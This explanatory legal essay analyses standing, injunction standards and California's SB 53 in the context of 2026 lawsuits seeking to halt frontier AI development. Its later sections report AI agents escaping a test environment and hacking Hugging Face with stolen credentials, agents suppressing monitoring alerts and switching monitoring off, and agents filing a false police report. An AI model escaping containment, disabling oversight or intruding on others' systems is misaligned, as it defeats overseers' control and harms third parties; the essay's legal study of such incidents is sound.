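Standing is the requirement that a person who sues has a real stake in the outcome. In US federal courts, that person must show a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, that the defendant caused, and that a court could remedy.

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they expected the government to intercept their calls to contacts abroad. The Supreme Court threw the case out five to four because a future injury must be "certainly impending", and this one depended on a chain of guesses about what officials would do. A year later, in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*, the Court said a "substantial risk" of harm can also be enough, but it has never said how large a risk is substantial.

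Some courts accept a lower probability of harm when the harm would be worse. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. did so in *Mountain States Legal Foundation v. Glickman* (1996), about a forest plan that might have made wildfires more likely. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), the same court considered a rule that allowed continued use of a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The extra lifetime risk of skin cancer was about 1 in 200,000 per person. The court let an environmental group sue because two to four of its nearly half a million members would probably get cancer as a result.

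State courts can set their own standing rules, and the main suits to stop AI development are in state courts. California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), a general statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, lets private parties sue only if they have lost money or property. A charity worried about extinction might still qualify, because the state's supreme court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its existing mission, as long as the work isn't preparation for the lawsuit. The US Supreme Court was stricter about federal cases the next year, saying in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing".

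Attorneys general rarely have this problem, because consumer protection statutes expressly authorise them to sue.

A claim must also be ripe, meaning that the dispute has developed far enough for a judge to decide it. In *Texas v. United States* (1998), the Supreme Court refused to rule on how Texas might one day discipline failing school districts, because the events might never occur. For the same reason, a court would probably refuse to decide a suit over a type of AI model that nobody has started to build. The claim would be much riper if a company were already training the model and its earlier models had broken into other people's computers.

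### How likely must the harm be?

The leading federal case on preliminary injunctions is *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). Environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California because it could injure whales. Lower courts granted an injunction after finding a "possibility" of irreparable harm, but the Supreme Court said that such harm must be likely. It added that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed the harm to the whales in any case. A claimant who proves that an injury is likely can therefore still lose if the judge decides that the order's burdens outweigh that injury.

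If "likely" means more than 50%, hardly any claim about an AI catastrophe could meet the test, because even most experts who are very worried give lower odds. But some statutes require the state to show that a violation is coming, which may be much easier to predict than a disaster. Florida's consumer protection statute lets the attorney general seek an order against anyone who is "likely to violate" it, and California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) covers anyone who "proposes to engage" in unfair competition. If a law forbids creating a danger, the state can win by proving the danger, without showing that a disaster is likely.

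Courts can forbid a public nuisance before it begins. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares, such as clean water or safe streets. The traditional test was strict. In the English case *Fletcher v. Bealey* (1885), a paper manufacturer tried to stop a company from heaping chemical waste beside the river that supplied his mill. The judge refused because the danger was not imminent, and also because someone might find a way to make the waste harmless before it reached the water. An AI company could similarly argue that safety research still under way might remove a danger before it causes harm.

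American courts have sometimes been more willing to act. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), a company had a state permit to bury toxic waste above an abandoned coal mine in Illinois. The villagers' experts said the ground would sink and release the chemicals, and the company's experts disagreed. The Illinois Supreme Court found that serious harm was highly probable and ordered the company to close the site and dig up the waste. Justice Howard Ryan agreed with the result but thought "highly probable" was too demanding a test to use in every case. He wanted courts to accept a smaller chance of harm when the harm would be more severe. Otherwise, he wrote, a company could carry on until it had brought a community "to the brink of certain disaster".

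No other judge joined Ryan's opinion, so an AI claimant could cite it as persuasive but not binding authority. Cases about statutes that forbid people to "endanger" the public give his approach stronger support.

### Why "endanger" needs less proof than "cause"

In the early 1970s, the Reserve Mining Company was dumping about 67,000 tons of waste rock a day into Lake Superior from its iron ore plant in Silver Bay, Minnesota. The waste contained fibres similar to asbestos, and some had reached Duluth's drinking water. The plant also released fibres into the air. The US government and three states sued. In April 1974, after a long trial, Judge Miles Lord ordered the plant to close immediately, but an appeals court suspended his order within two days.

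Doctors knew that breathing large amounts of asbestos caused cancer in workers, but not whether drinking much smaller amounts was harmful. Such cancers take decades to appear, so Duluth's hospital records could not yet show whether it was. In *Reserve Mining v. EPA* (1975), the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, said that harm was not more likely than not and that the evidence supported only a "reasonable medical concern for the public health".

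Reserve lost anyway. The federal water pollution statute applied to discharges "endangering the health or welfare of persons", and the court read "endangering" to include potential harm. It then weighed the possible cancers against the effects of closure, including the loss of more than 3,000 jobs. The court required the company to control its air emissions promptly but gave it a reasonable time to move its waste onto land. The uncertainty affected how quickly Reserve had to act but did not excuse it from acting.

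In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the appeals court in Washington upheld, by five votes to four, an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) order that refiners cut the lead in petrol in stages. The Clean Air Act allowed the agency to restrict a fuel additive that "will endanger the public health". Manufacturers of lead additives objected that the EPA had not proved that lead from exhausts had harmed anyone. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that people can be endangered without being harmed, as when a hurricane threatens a town and then misses it. He explained that danger depends on both the probability and the severity of harm, so a small chance of a great harm can endanger people as much as a large chance of a small one. The court would not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect" under a precautionary statute.

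A statute that penalised a company for "causing" illness would have required the government to prove much more, namely that people were ill and that Reserve's fibres or the refiners' lead had made them ill. In Duluth it had no evidence that the fibres had done so, and Reserve would probably have won.

SB 53 uses both kinds of wording. Its phrase "foreseeable and material risk" is close to "endanger", while its duty to report a loss of control applies when the loss of control causes death or injury. But the act does not ban creating a catastrophic risk, so the attorney general cannot use it to stop a dangerous project before it causes harm.

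The two pollution cases offer only limited help to an AI claimant. In *Ethyl*, the EPA had already assessed the evidence, and the judges asked only whether its conclusion was reasonable. No agency has done this for frontier AI under the state laws, so the judge would have to find the facts. *Reserve Mining* is the closer precedent on this point, because the government sued the company directly. Four years after *Ethyl*, in the benzene case, the Supreme Court required a workplace regulator to prove a "significant" risk. The pollution cases also involved known poisons, asbestos and lead, and the dispute was about how much of them was dangerous. An AI claimant has no evidence comparable to the deaths of thousands of asbestos workers, because no advanced model has yet caused deaths on that scale.

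### The suit against the Large Hadron Collider

*Sancho v. Department of Energy* is one of the few American cases in which someone asked a court to prevent the end of the world. In March 2008, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in federal court in Hawaii to delay the start of the Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva that smashes particles together, until there had been further safety reviews. They said that its collisions might create microscopic black holes that would grow and swallow the Earth, or "strangelets", hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more strangelets.

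Physicists at CERN, the European organisation that runs the Large Hadron Collider, had published their reasons for thinking it safe. The main one was that cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth for billions of years without destroying it, in collisions at least as energetic as the collider's.

The court did not have to decide whether the collider was dangerous. Wagner and Sancho relied mainly on a statute that requires the US government to study the environmental effects of "major federal actions". Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case in September 2008 because the collider was not a major federal action. The United States had contributed $531 million, a small share of the total cost, and did not control the machine. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal for lack of standing. It called Wagner's fear speculative. It also said that the government's failure to write a report would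 not cause the Earth's destruction, and that an order against the government could not stop CERN.

The second of these reasons would not help OpenAI or Google, because they build and control their own models. The first might help them, but Wagner was contradicting the people who ran the collider, while anyone who sues an AI company can quote its chief executive to support their claim.

The law professor Eric Johnson asked in "The Black Hole Case" (2009) what a judge should have done if the suit had gone ahead. A judge cannot check the physics, and almost everyone who can has a career that depends on particle physics. Johnson thought a court could still examine how the experts had reached their conclusion. Physicists had first said that colliders lacked the energy to create black holes. When new theories suggested that the collider might create them after all, physicists argued instead that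 the black holes would evaporate. Johnson thought the need to keep replacing a safety argument was a reason to doubt it. He also wanted judges to look for calculation errors, groupthink and financial interest, which they are used to finding in other kinds of case.

His method would help in an AI case, although it could support either side. A judge could ask whether a company had loosened its own safety thresholds as its models approached them, and whether the staff who assessed a model could have delayed its release. But the judge would also have to examine executives' warnings that a product might destroy civilisation, because these warnings also present the product as extraordinarily powerful, which may appeal to investors.

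### Two experts and 10,000 deaths

Suppose that a state wants to stop a company from releasing a model. The state's expert says there is a 1 in 100 chance that the release will lead to an attack that kills 10,000 people. The company's expert says the chance is 1 in a million. Multiplying each probability by the number of deaths gives the expected deaths:

- state's expert: 1/100 × 10,000 = 100
- company's expert: 1/1,000,000 × 10,000 = 0.01

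If the state must prove that the attack is more likely than not to happen, it loses whichever expert the judge believes, because even the higher estimate, 1%, is far below 50%. A court that applied this test to every catastrophe would allow a 49% chance of 10,000 deaths.

A test of expected harm avoids that result. If the judge values a life at $10 million, the expected loss is $1 billion on the state's estimate and $100,000 on the company's. Whether a delay costing $200 million is worthwhile therefore depends on which estimate the judge believes.

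The ruling also depends on how the judge handles any remaining doubt. Suppose she thinks the company's expert has a 60% chance of being right and the state's expert has a 40% chance. Under the usual civil standard of proof, she would accept the company's figure of 0.01 expected deaths and refuse the order. If she instead weighted the two estimates by those probabilities, she would get about 40 expected deaths, valued at $400 million, and grant the order.

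A statistician would probably average the experts' estimates, weighting each by its chance of being right, but this rewards exaggeration. Even if the judge gave the state's expert only a 1% chance of being right, his estimate would still add one expected death, a hundred times the company's whole figure. Claimants would look for the most alarming expert they could find. The problem is worse with extinction, because a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths. On that reasoning, the court should have let Wagner and Sancho stop the collider unless the judge was almost certain that they were wrong. Courts therefore have good reason to ask whether there is real evidence for a danger before they multiply its probability by the number of people it could kill.

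Very low estimates have a weakness too. The Oxford researchers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued in "Probing the Improbable" (2010) that a tiny probability is only as trustworthy as the reasoning behind it. If the company's expert puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that she has made a mistake and the true risk in that case is 1 in 1,000, the overall risk is about 11 in a million. That is eleven times her estimate, though still only 0.11 expected deaths. A judge should be suspicious of such a low estimate from an expert in a field only a few years old.

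A legislature can make some cases easier to prove by forbidding conduct that creates a risk of attack, so that the state does not have to prove that an attack is coming.

### The 2026 suits to stop AI development

The frontier AI statutes contain no such prohibition, so people who want a court to stop AI development have turned to older and more general laws. In 2023, the proposed class action in Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices* asked for a temporary freeze on OpenAI's products, although its main complaint was about personal data. The cases filed in 2026 put much more emphasis on loss of control. Lawyers have their doubts about such claims, according to Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*

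On 12 November, four nonprofits (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want two court orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would forbid each company to develop or deploy any system more capable than its best system when the suit was filed. The other would stop the companies from using AI to autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable systems.

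The plaintiffs are suing under the UCL. Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, lists the public policies that they say the companies have violated: promoting the safe development of frontier AI, keeping businesses from creating a public nuisance, and protecting computers from unauthorised access. The plaintiffs also cite a California law that bars AI developers from using the defence that their system caused the harm autonomously. Their lawyer Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, argues in Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* that the companies are creating a nuisance by "knowingly developing and deploying AI systems that pose catastrophic risk".

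Much of the evidence in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) comes from the companies' own statements. The complaint quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI will go "really, really badly" at about 25%, and Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The rest of the evidence is mainly a list of recent incidents. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a supposedly protected environment and hacked another company's platform. Other agents tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government health database, and sent a false report to the police in Philadelphia.

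The quotations help show that the companies knew of the danger, but they are weaker evidence of how large it is. Amodei's 25% is an opinion about the future of AI in general, and a judge could not tell from it how much Anthropic's next model would add to the danger. The incidents are better evidence because they happened and each involved a particular developer's system. They show that companies have lost control of agents more than once. But to connect a false police report to a risk of mass death, the nonprofits need expert evidence about what more capable systems would do, and the companies will contest whether the judge should hear it.

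Standing may be less of an obstacle than it looks. EconoTimes reports that, according to the complaint, Irreplaceable moved resources from other work to deal with AI risks. Such a diversion is roughly what *California Medical Association* requires, provided AI threatened a mission the organisation already had.

Meta declined to comment on the lawsuit and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The industry's case on the public interest will probably resemble an argument that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had made in August. Athrappully quotes him as saying that past technological advances caused fear at the time but left more people with prosperity, health and freedom.

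The companies' best legal argument is probably that a court is the wrong institution to decide the nonprofits' case. California's appeal courts sometimes decline UCL cases that would require them to set complex economic policy, as in *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), and halting the main product of five of the world's most prominent companies would be economic policy on a very large scale. The companies could add that the legislature considered frontier AI in 2025 and chose, in SB 53, to require disclosure. But that choice does not make all other conduct lawful. The California Supreme Court held in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999) that a statute blocks a UCL claim only if it clearly permits the conduct or bars the claim, and SB 53 appears to do neither.

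No judge had ruled on any of this when the first reports appeared in mid-November.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June over harm to ChatGPT users. On 28 September he also asked the court to halt OpenAI's development of new models (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). Under the order he requested, OpenAI could not develop any AI model "without independent third-party guardrails and approval". It would also have to stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida and stop misrepresenting how safe it is (WLRN, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*).

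Uthmeier says OpenAI's leaders have already conceded the case. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* quotes him calling the motion a rare one that "the Defendants themselves have publicly endorsed". The motion cites Altman's statement to the UN Security Council that OpenAI should not train models without "an extremely strong case" that people can keep them under control. According to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*, it also cites Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board, who sees a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control very soon.

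OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told reporters that he wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". The pause makes an emergency order look less urgent, but an order could still be useful because OpenAI alone decides when the pause ends. Pusateri's point is somewhat persuasive as an argument about the remedy, because an order against OpenAI would do little to reduce the total risk if its competitors kept training their own models.

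To get a temporary injunction in Florida, a claimant normally has to show that irreparable harm is likely. Florida has tried to avoid this requirement in its case against OpenAI. Tom's Hardware reports that the state argues in its motion that the attorney general needs only a "clear legal right" to relief, which he can establish by showing that he is likely to win the case. The injunction would then depend on the strength of the underlying claims, but those claims give little support to an order to stop training. EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* describes the alleged nuisance as the marketing, promotion, sale and distribution of ChatGPT in Florida. If the state proves that OpenAI misled parents, a judge could easily order the company to stop misleading them, but would find it much harder to justify ordering it to stop training a model that no parent has used.

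OpenAI has so far only delayed the case. It tried to move the case to federal court, but Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back. The motion was still pending on 12 November, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI's defence in private suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University suggests how it may answer the claims about ChatGPT. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that the company argued in those suits that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and isn't a product.

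On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. (California's attorney general is suing separately.) The eight states allege that the company misled the public about ChatGPT's safety and created a public nuisance. Most of their allegations concern harm that has already happened, including the encouragement of self-harm and help with planning violence. They want civil penalties and damages. According to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*, they also want an order barring OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values.

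Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* quotes one state's claim that the public "has suffered irreparable harm", including "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". This claim treats the threat as an injury people have already suffered. Statutes that forbid endangerment rest on the same idea, but a court may well refuse to read it into a consumer protection law, which mostly concerns what a company told its customers. Kansas makes the allegation more concrete by listing cases in which OpenAI's models hacked other companies and deceived their users.

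OpenAI did not immediately comment on the suits, and no court had found the allegations to be true when Geo News published *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) the next day.

### Could a court enforce such an order?

An injunction has to be more precise than a statute, because disobeying it is contempt of court. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65(d) requires an injunction to describe "in reasonable detail" what it forbids, without referring to the complaint or another document, and Florida has a similar rule. In *Swift & Co. v. United States* (1905), an antitrust case against meat packers, Justice Holmes wrote that the defendants should know what they may not do "as accurately as the case permits", and narrowed an order that came close to simply telling them to obey the law.

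A vague order is also hard to enforce. In *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019), the Supreme Court said a federal court should not hold anyone in civil contempt if there is a "fair ground of doubt" about whether the order prohibited what they did. State courts have their own versions of this rule. An AI company with good lawyers could find a fair ground of doubt in most of the orders these suits request.

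The nonprofits' main order depends on the phrase "more capable". A new model might be better than its predecessor at mathematics and worse at hacking, and the same model can do more when a company gives it better tools. A developer might discover that a model is more capable only after training it, when the developer would already have broken the order. A judge could replace "more capable" with a limit on computing operations for each training run, which is easier to check. But companies keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing, so models trained within the limit would gradually become more capable. The order against autonomous AI research would also be hard to apply, because engineers already use models to write code and a company could always say that a person was in charge.

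The eight states' order would be the hardest to enforce. People disagree about what human values are, researchers have no accepted test for whether a model is aligned with them, and "self-improving" could describe anything from a model that rewrites its own training code to one that helps an engineer fix a bug. But the order would shift the burden of proof to OpenAI, so disagreement among experts about whether its models were aligned would count against the company. In practice this might amount to a permanent ban, because nobody knows what evidence would satisfy the judge.

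Compliance with Florida's order is easier to check because it depends on whether an outside body approved a model before OpenAI began work on it. The judge would still have to name that body, specify what it should look for, and narrow the phrase "any artificial intelligence models", which as written would cover a spam filter.

The order might also fail to stop training outside Florida. Tom's Hardware points out that the Florida statute makes an injunction "effective throughout the state", while OpenAI can train its models elsewhere. A court with jurisdiction over a company can sometimes order it to stop doing something in another state, but OpenAI would argue that a Florida county court cannot set research policy for the whole country.

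Judges have better options if they issue narrower orders. In *Reserve Mining*, the court could identify one stream of waste and tell the company where to put it. The closest equivalent in AI is the escape of agents from their test environments. A court could order a company to keep agents in training off the public internet, have an outside engineer test the barrier before each run, and report any breach within a day. It could use server logs to check whether the company had obeyed, and incidents that OpenAI has already admitted would serve as evidence. But such an order would not give the nonprofits what they want most, which is to stop anyone from building a more capable model.

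## What did the first year of enforcement show?

A watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 less than six weeks after the act took effect. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked another company, and California said the act did not require a report. In November, the state sued OpenAI over the hack, relying on two much older laws.

### What OpenAI had promised for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, the document OpenAI uses to classify models by risk and set safeguards. A model in this category could help someone do serious damage by hacking, especially if it ran automatically or at scale.

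OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so breaching the framework would also violate the act.

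OpenAI answered that the framework did not require the safeguards for this model. The two sides disagreed about what triggers them:

- The Midas Project's reading is that high cybersecurity risk is enough on its own.
- OpenAI's reading is that high cybersecurity risk must occur "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods.

The phrase "in conjunction with" comes from the safety report that OpenAI published with the model. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the report to clarify what it meant. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

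The case would also be harder to prove on OpenAI's reading. On the Midas Project's reading, the state would only have to show that OpenAI had put the model in the high category, which Altman said publicly, and that the safeguards were missing. On OpenAI's reading, the state would also have to show that the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI says the model did not, citing proxy tests and its own experts' judgement, but also says it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replies that OpenAI therefore cannot prove the model lacked it, and points out that a less advanced predecessor topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

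That reply is stronger in public debate than it would be in court, where the state has the burden of proof. If nobody can measure long-range autonomy, the state will struggle to prove that a model has it. A developer therefore gains a legal advantage, whether or not it means to, by making a safeguard depend on a capability it cannot measure well. It would give up that advantage by promising to apply the safeguard unless it could rule the capability out.

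### Why the vagueness moved into OpenAI's document

Because SB 53 leaves each company to write its own safety promises, a judge in this case would have to interpret OpenAI's Preparedness Framework more than the act. A judge interpreting an unclear statute can look at committee reports, earlier cases and regulators' guidance, but most of the evidence about what the framework's words mean would come from OpenAI, the defendant.

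A ruling on a company's own framework would also settle less than a ruling on a statute, because a court's interpretation of a statute applies to every company. A decision about one phrase in OpenAI's framework would do little to clarify Anthropic's or Google's, and OpenAI could rewrite the phrase the next day.

It isn't obvious how a judge should read such a document. California's Civil Code requires courts to resolve any remaining uncertainty in a contract against whoever caused it. Applied to the framework, that rule would favour the state, because OpenAI chose the words. The Midas Project similarly argues that OpenAI should have cleared up any confusion before the release. But the framework is not a contract, and courts often give the benefit of the doubt to someone facing a penalty.

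Federal agencies that interpret their own regulations may be a closer comparison. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court said judges should defer to an agency's reading only if the regulation is genuinely ambiguous and the reading is reasonable, and should not defer to a reading the agency adopted merely for convenience in a lawsuit. It helps OpenAI that it published its reading before the Midas Project's accusation, but it published that reading alongside the model that the reading exempted.

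If the safety report materially changed the framework, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days, but if the report only explained what the framework already meant, OpenAI had nothing to revise. Calvin criticized the company for neither following its plan nor updating it, though an update would have been easy. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the act requires so little of companies, which can adopt whatever plan they like and change it when they need to. On the Midas Project's account, then, OpenAI could have complied with SB 53 either by adding the safeguards or by editing the framework.

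OpenAI could not avoid a penalty just by showing that it had honestly misread its own framework. The act's good-faith exception covers statements, such as the company's claim that it was "confident" in its compliance, but not the duty to follow the framework. An honest mistake might reduce the penalty, which depends on how severe the violation was.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, appears to have taken no public action over the release. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The office may have found the case weak or may still be examining it. No court has decided which reading is right, so other companies do not know how a judge would treat an unclear promise of their own.

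### Did SB 53 cover the Hugging Face hack?

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, for about two and a half days. The state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the hack fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes soon afterwards, which did not trigger the law either.

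The hack can be compared with each of the four kinds of critical safety incident that a developer must report:

| SB 53's category | Does the hack fit? |
|---|---|
| Access to, alteration or theft of a frontier model's weights, resulting in death or injury | No. There are no reports of anyone dying or being hurt. |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Probably not. The conduct fits the definition, but the damage was far too small. |
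| Loss of control that causes death or injury | No. OpenAI lost control, but again without reported injuries. |
| Deception of the developer that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable. It depends on what counts as deception and how much the risk increased. |

The hack closely resembled the catastrophic risks that legislators feared. OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and the act lists both. But the harm was far below the act's thresholds for casualties or property damage. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets. A lawyer could argue that the hack still fits the act's category for materialised catastrophic risk because part of the risk materialised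 when the attack began, but it would be strange to say that a risk of mass death had materialised when nobody had died.

Deception is the only category that leaves much room for argument. The act excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it, but OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to hack, not their willingness to deceive OpenAI, so the exclusion probably does not apply. The state would still have to show that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. Breaking out of a closed environment is not necessarily deceptive, any more than climbing over a wall is. The agents also used stolen credentials, which is a kind of deception, but they used them to get into Hugging Face's systems, and the act counts only deception that targets the developer.

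The state would then have to prove that this deception demonstrated "materially increased" catastrophic risk. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot", which would help the state's case. However, the act does not specify what the increase is measured against. An incident might reveal an existing danger without adding to it, and a company could argue that only added danger counts as an increase.

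A later discovery fits the category better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). These agents were in ordinary use, and the monitoring was OpenAI's own. Whether the agents deceived anyone would depend on how they disabled the monitoring and suppressed the alerts, and it would still be unclear whether they increased risk.

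The act therefore missed the Hugging Face hack mainly because legislators set its conditions too high to cover an autonomous attack on another company, not because its language was vague. Two of the four categories clearly require death or injury, and a third sets a very high threshold of harm. A court can easily check those conditions. The fourth category is the vaguest, and the only one that might have covered the hack.

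State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have accepted his earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill would have required a developer to report an incident that "demonstrably increases the risk" of critical harm, even if nobody was injured. This included incidents in which a model acted autonomously in a way that no user had requested. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the hack increased the risk of a much larger disaster, but it would have found it harder to claim that the duty did not apply at all.

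The European Union's reporting duty is broader than California's in some respects. Its AI Act defines a serious incident to include serious harm to property and breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, as well as death and serious harm to health. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, but that similar future incidents may not have to be reported.

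A reporting duty probably would not have sped up disclosure of this hack much. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and OpenAI announced its own role on 21 July, well within SB 53's 15-day limit. Such a duty would matter more for incidents that no victim can reveal.

### The amendments OpenAI asked for

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the act. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal security controls.

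OpenAI proposed defining a serious incident narrowly, as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition would have covered the Hugging Face hack without proof of injury or an increased risk of catastrophe. It is also much easier to apply than SB 53's category for deception, because an engineer could usually tell from the records whether an agent had got past another company's security. The word "could" might extend the definition to some failed attempts.

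But the definition leaves out incidents that don't put another organisation's secrets at risk. It would not cover an agent that disabled OpenAI's monitoring. It probably would not cover one that escaped during training and only consulted a public chatbot either, which California says happened on 20 September.

Extending the act to models in training is less significant than it sounds, because SB 53's four categories already apply to a "frontier model" whether or not the developer has released it. A model might fall outside the act early in its training, before the computing used to train it passes the act's threshold. For a finished but unreleased model, the obstacle in July was the level of harm the act requires.

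The request, made ten days before the legislative session ended, does not appear to have produced an amendment. OpenAI dropped its opposition to four other California bills in September, and Newsom signed two of them the next day, creating a state framework for independent AI auditing, according to AI Central's commentary *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*. The commentary also argues that new legal duties suit the large laboratories, which can absorb the costs more easily than smaller developers, and that the remedies under discussion do not address the engineering decisions that led to the hack. The second criticism applies less to OpenAI's request about SB 53, which concerned the security of models under development.

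### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* describes the case as the first by a state specifically over the cyberattacks. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and the Civil Code's public nuisance provision, but not SB 53.

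The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public", and misled people about how safe its testing was. It says the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. It also says that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack and, by OpenAI's own account, learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it.

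Bonta told reporters that the law was simple: "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards", according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. But a judge would have to decide which safeguards would have been "proper" for OpenAI. California has tried to make that decision easier by alleging failures that would look bad under almost any standard. In the September chatbot incident, for example, it says that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes but the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. A judge who believed this could find the safeguards inadequate without defining exactly what would have been adequate.

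OpenAI has a serious argument that its tests are valuable. Developers sometimes remove a model's safeguards during evaluation to learn what it can do without them, and a company that never ran such tests would know less about the danger of its models. The state can reply that it objects to running the tests in an environment that the models could escape. The state argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

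### What the state must prove under the older laws

The state can win under the UCL by proving that a practice was "unlawful", "unfair" or "fraudulent". To prove a practice fraudulent, it must show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that anyone relied on them or lost money. The state alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments, and failed to follow its own internal policies. Staffing records and logs could show whether oversight was constant. If OpenAI said only that its safeguards were "robust", it could argue that this was an opinion too general to mislead anyone.

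OpenAI might also argue that its safety statements were part of a public debate and deserve strong free speech protection. The California Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), which concerned Nike's public defence of working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The court treated a company's factual statements about its own operations as commercial speech when the audience includes customers. States can regulate commercial speech that is misleading.

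The two laws can therefore treat the same broken promise differently. Under SB 53, a developer breaks the law by departing from its published framework, so the framework's exact wording is critical. Under the UCL, the state can use a company's internal policy, published or not, as evidence that its public assurances were false. The test is then how an ordinary reader would have understood those assurances, so arguing that the framework was ambiguous protects the company less.

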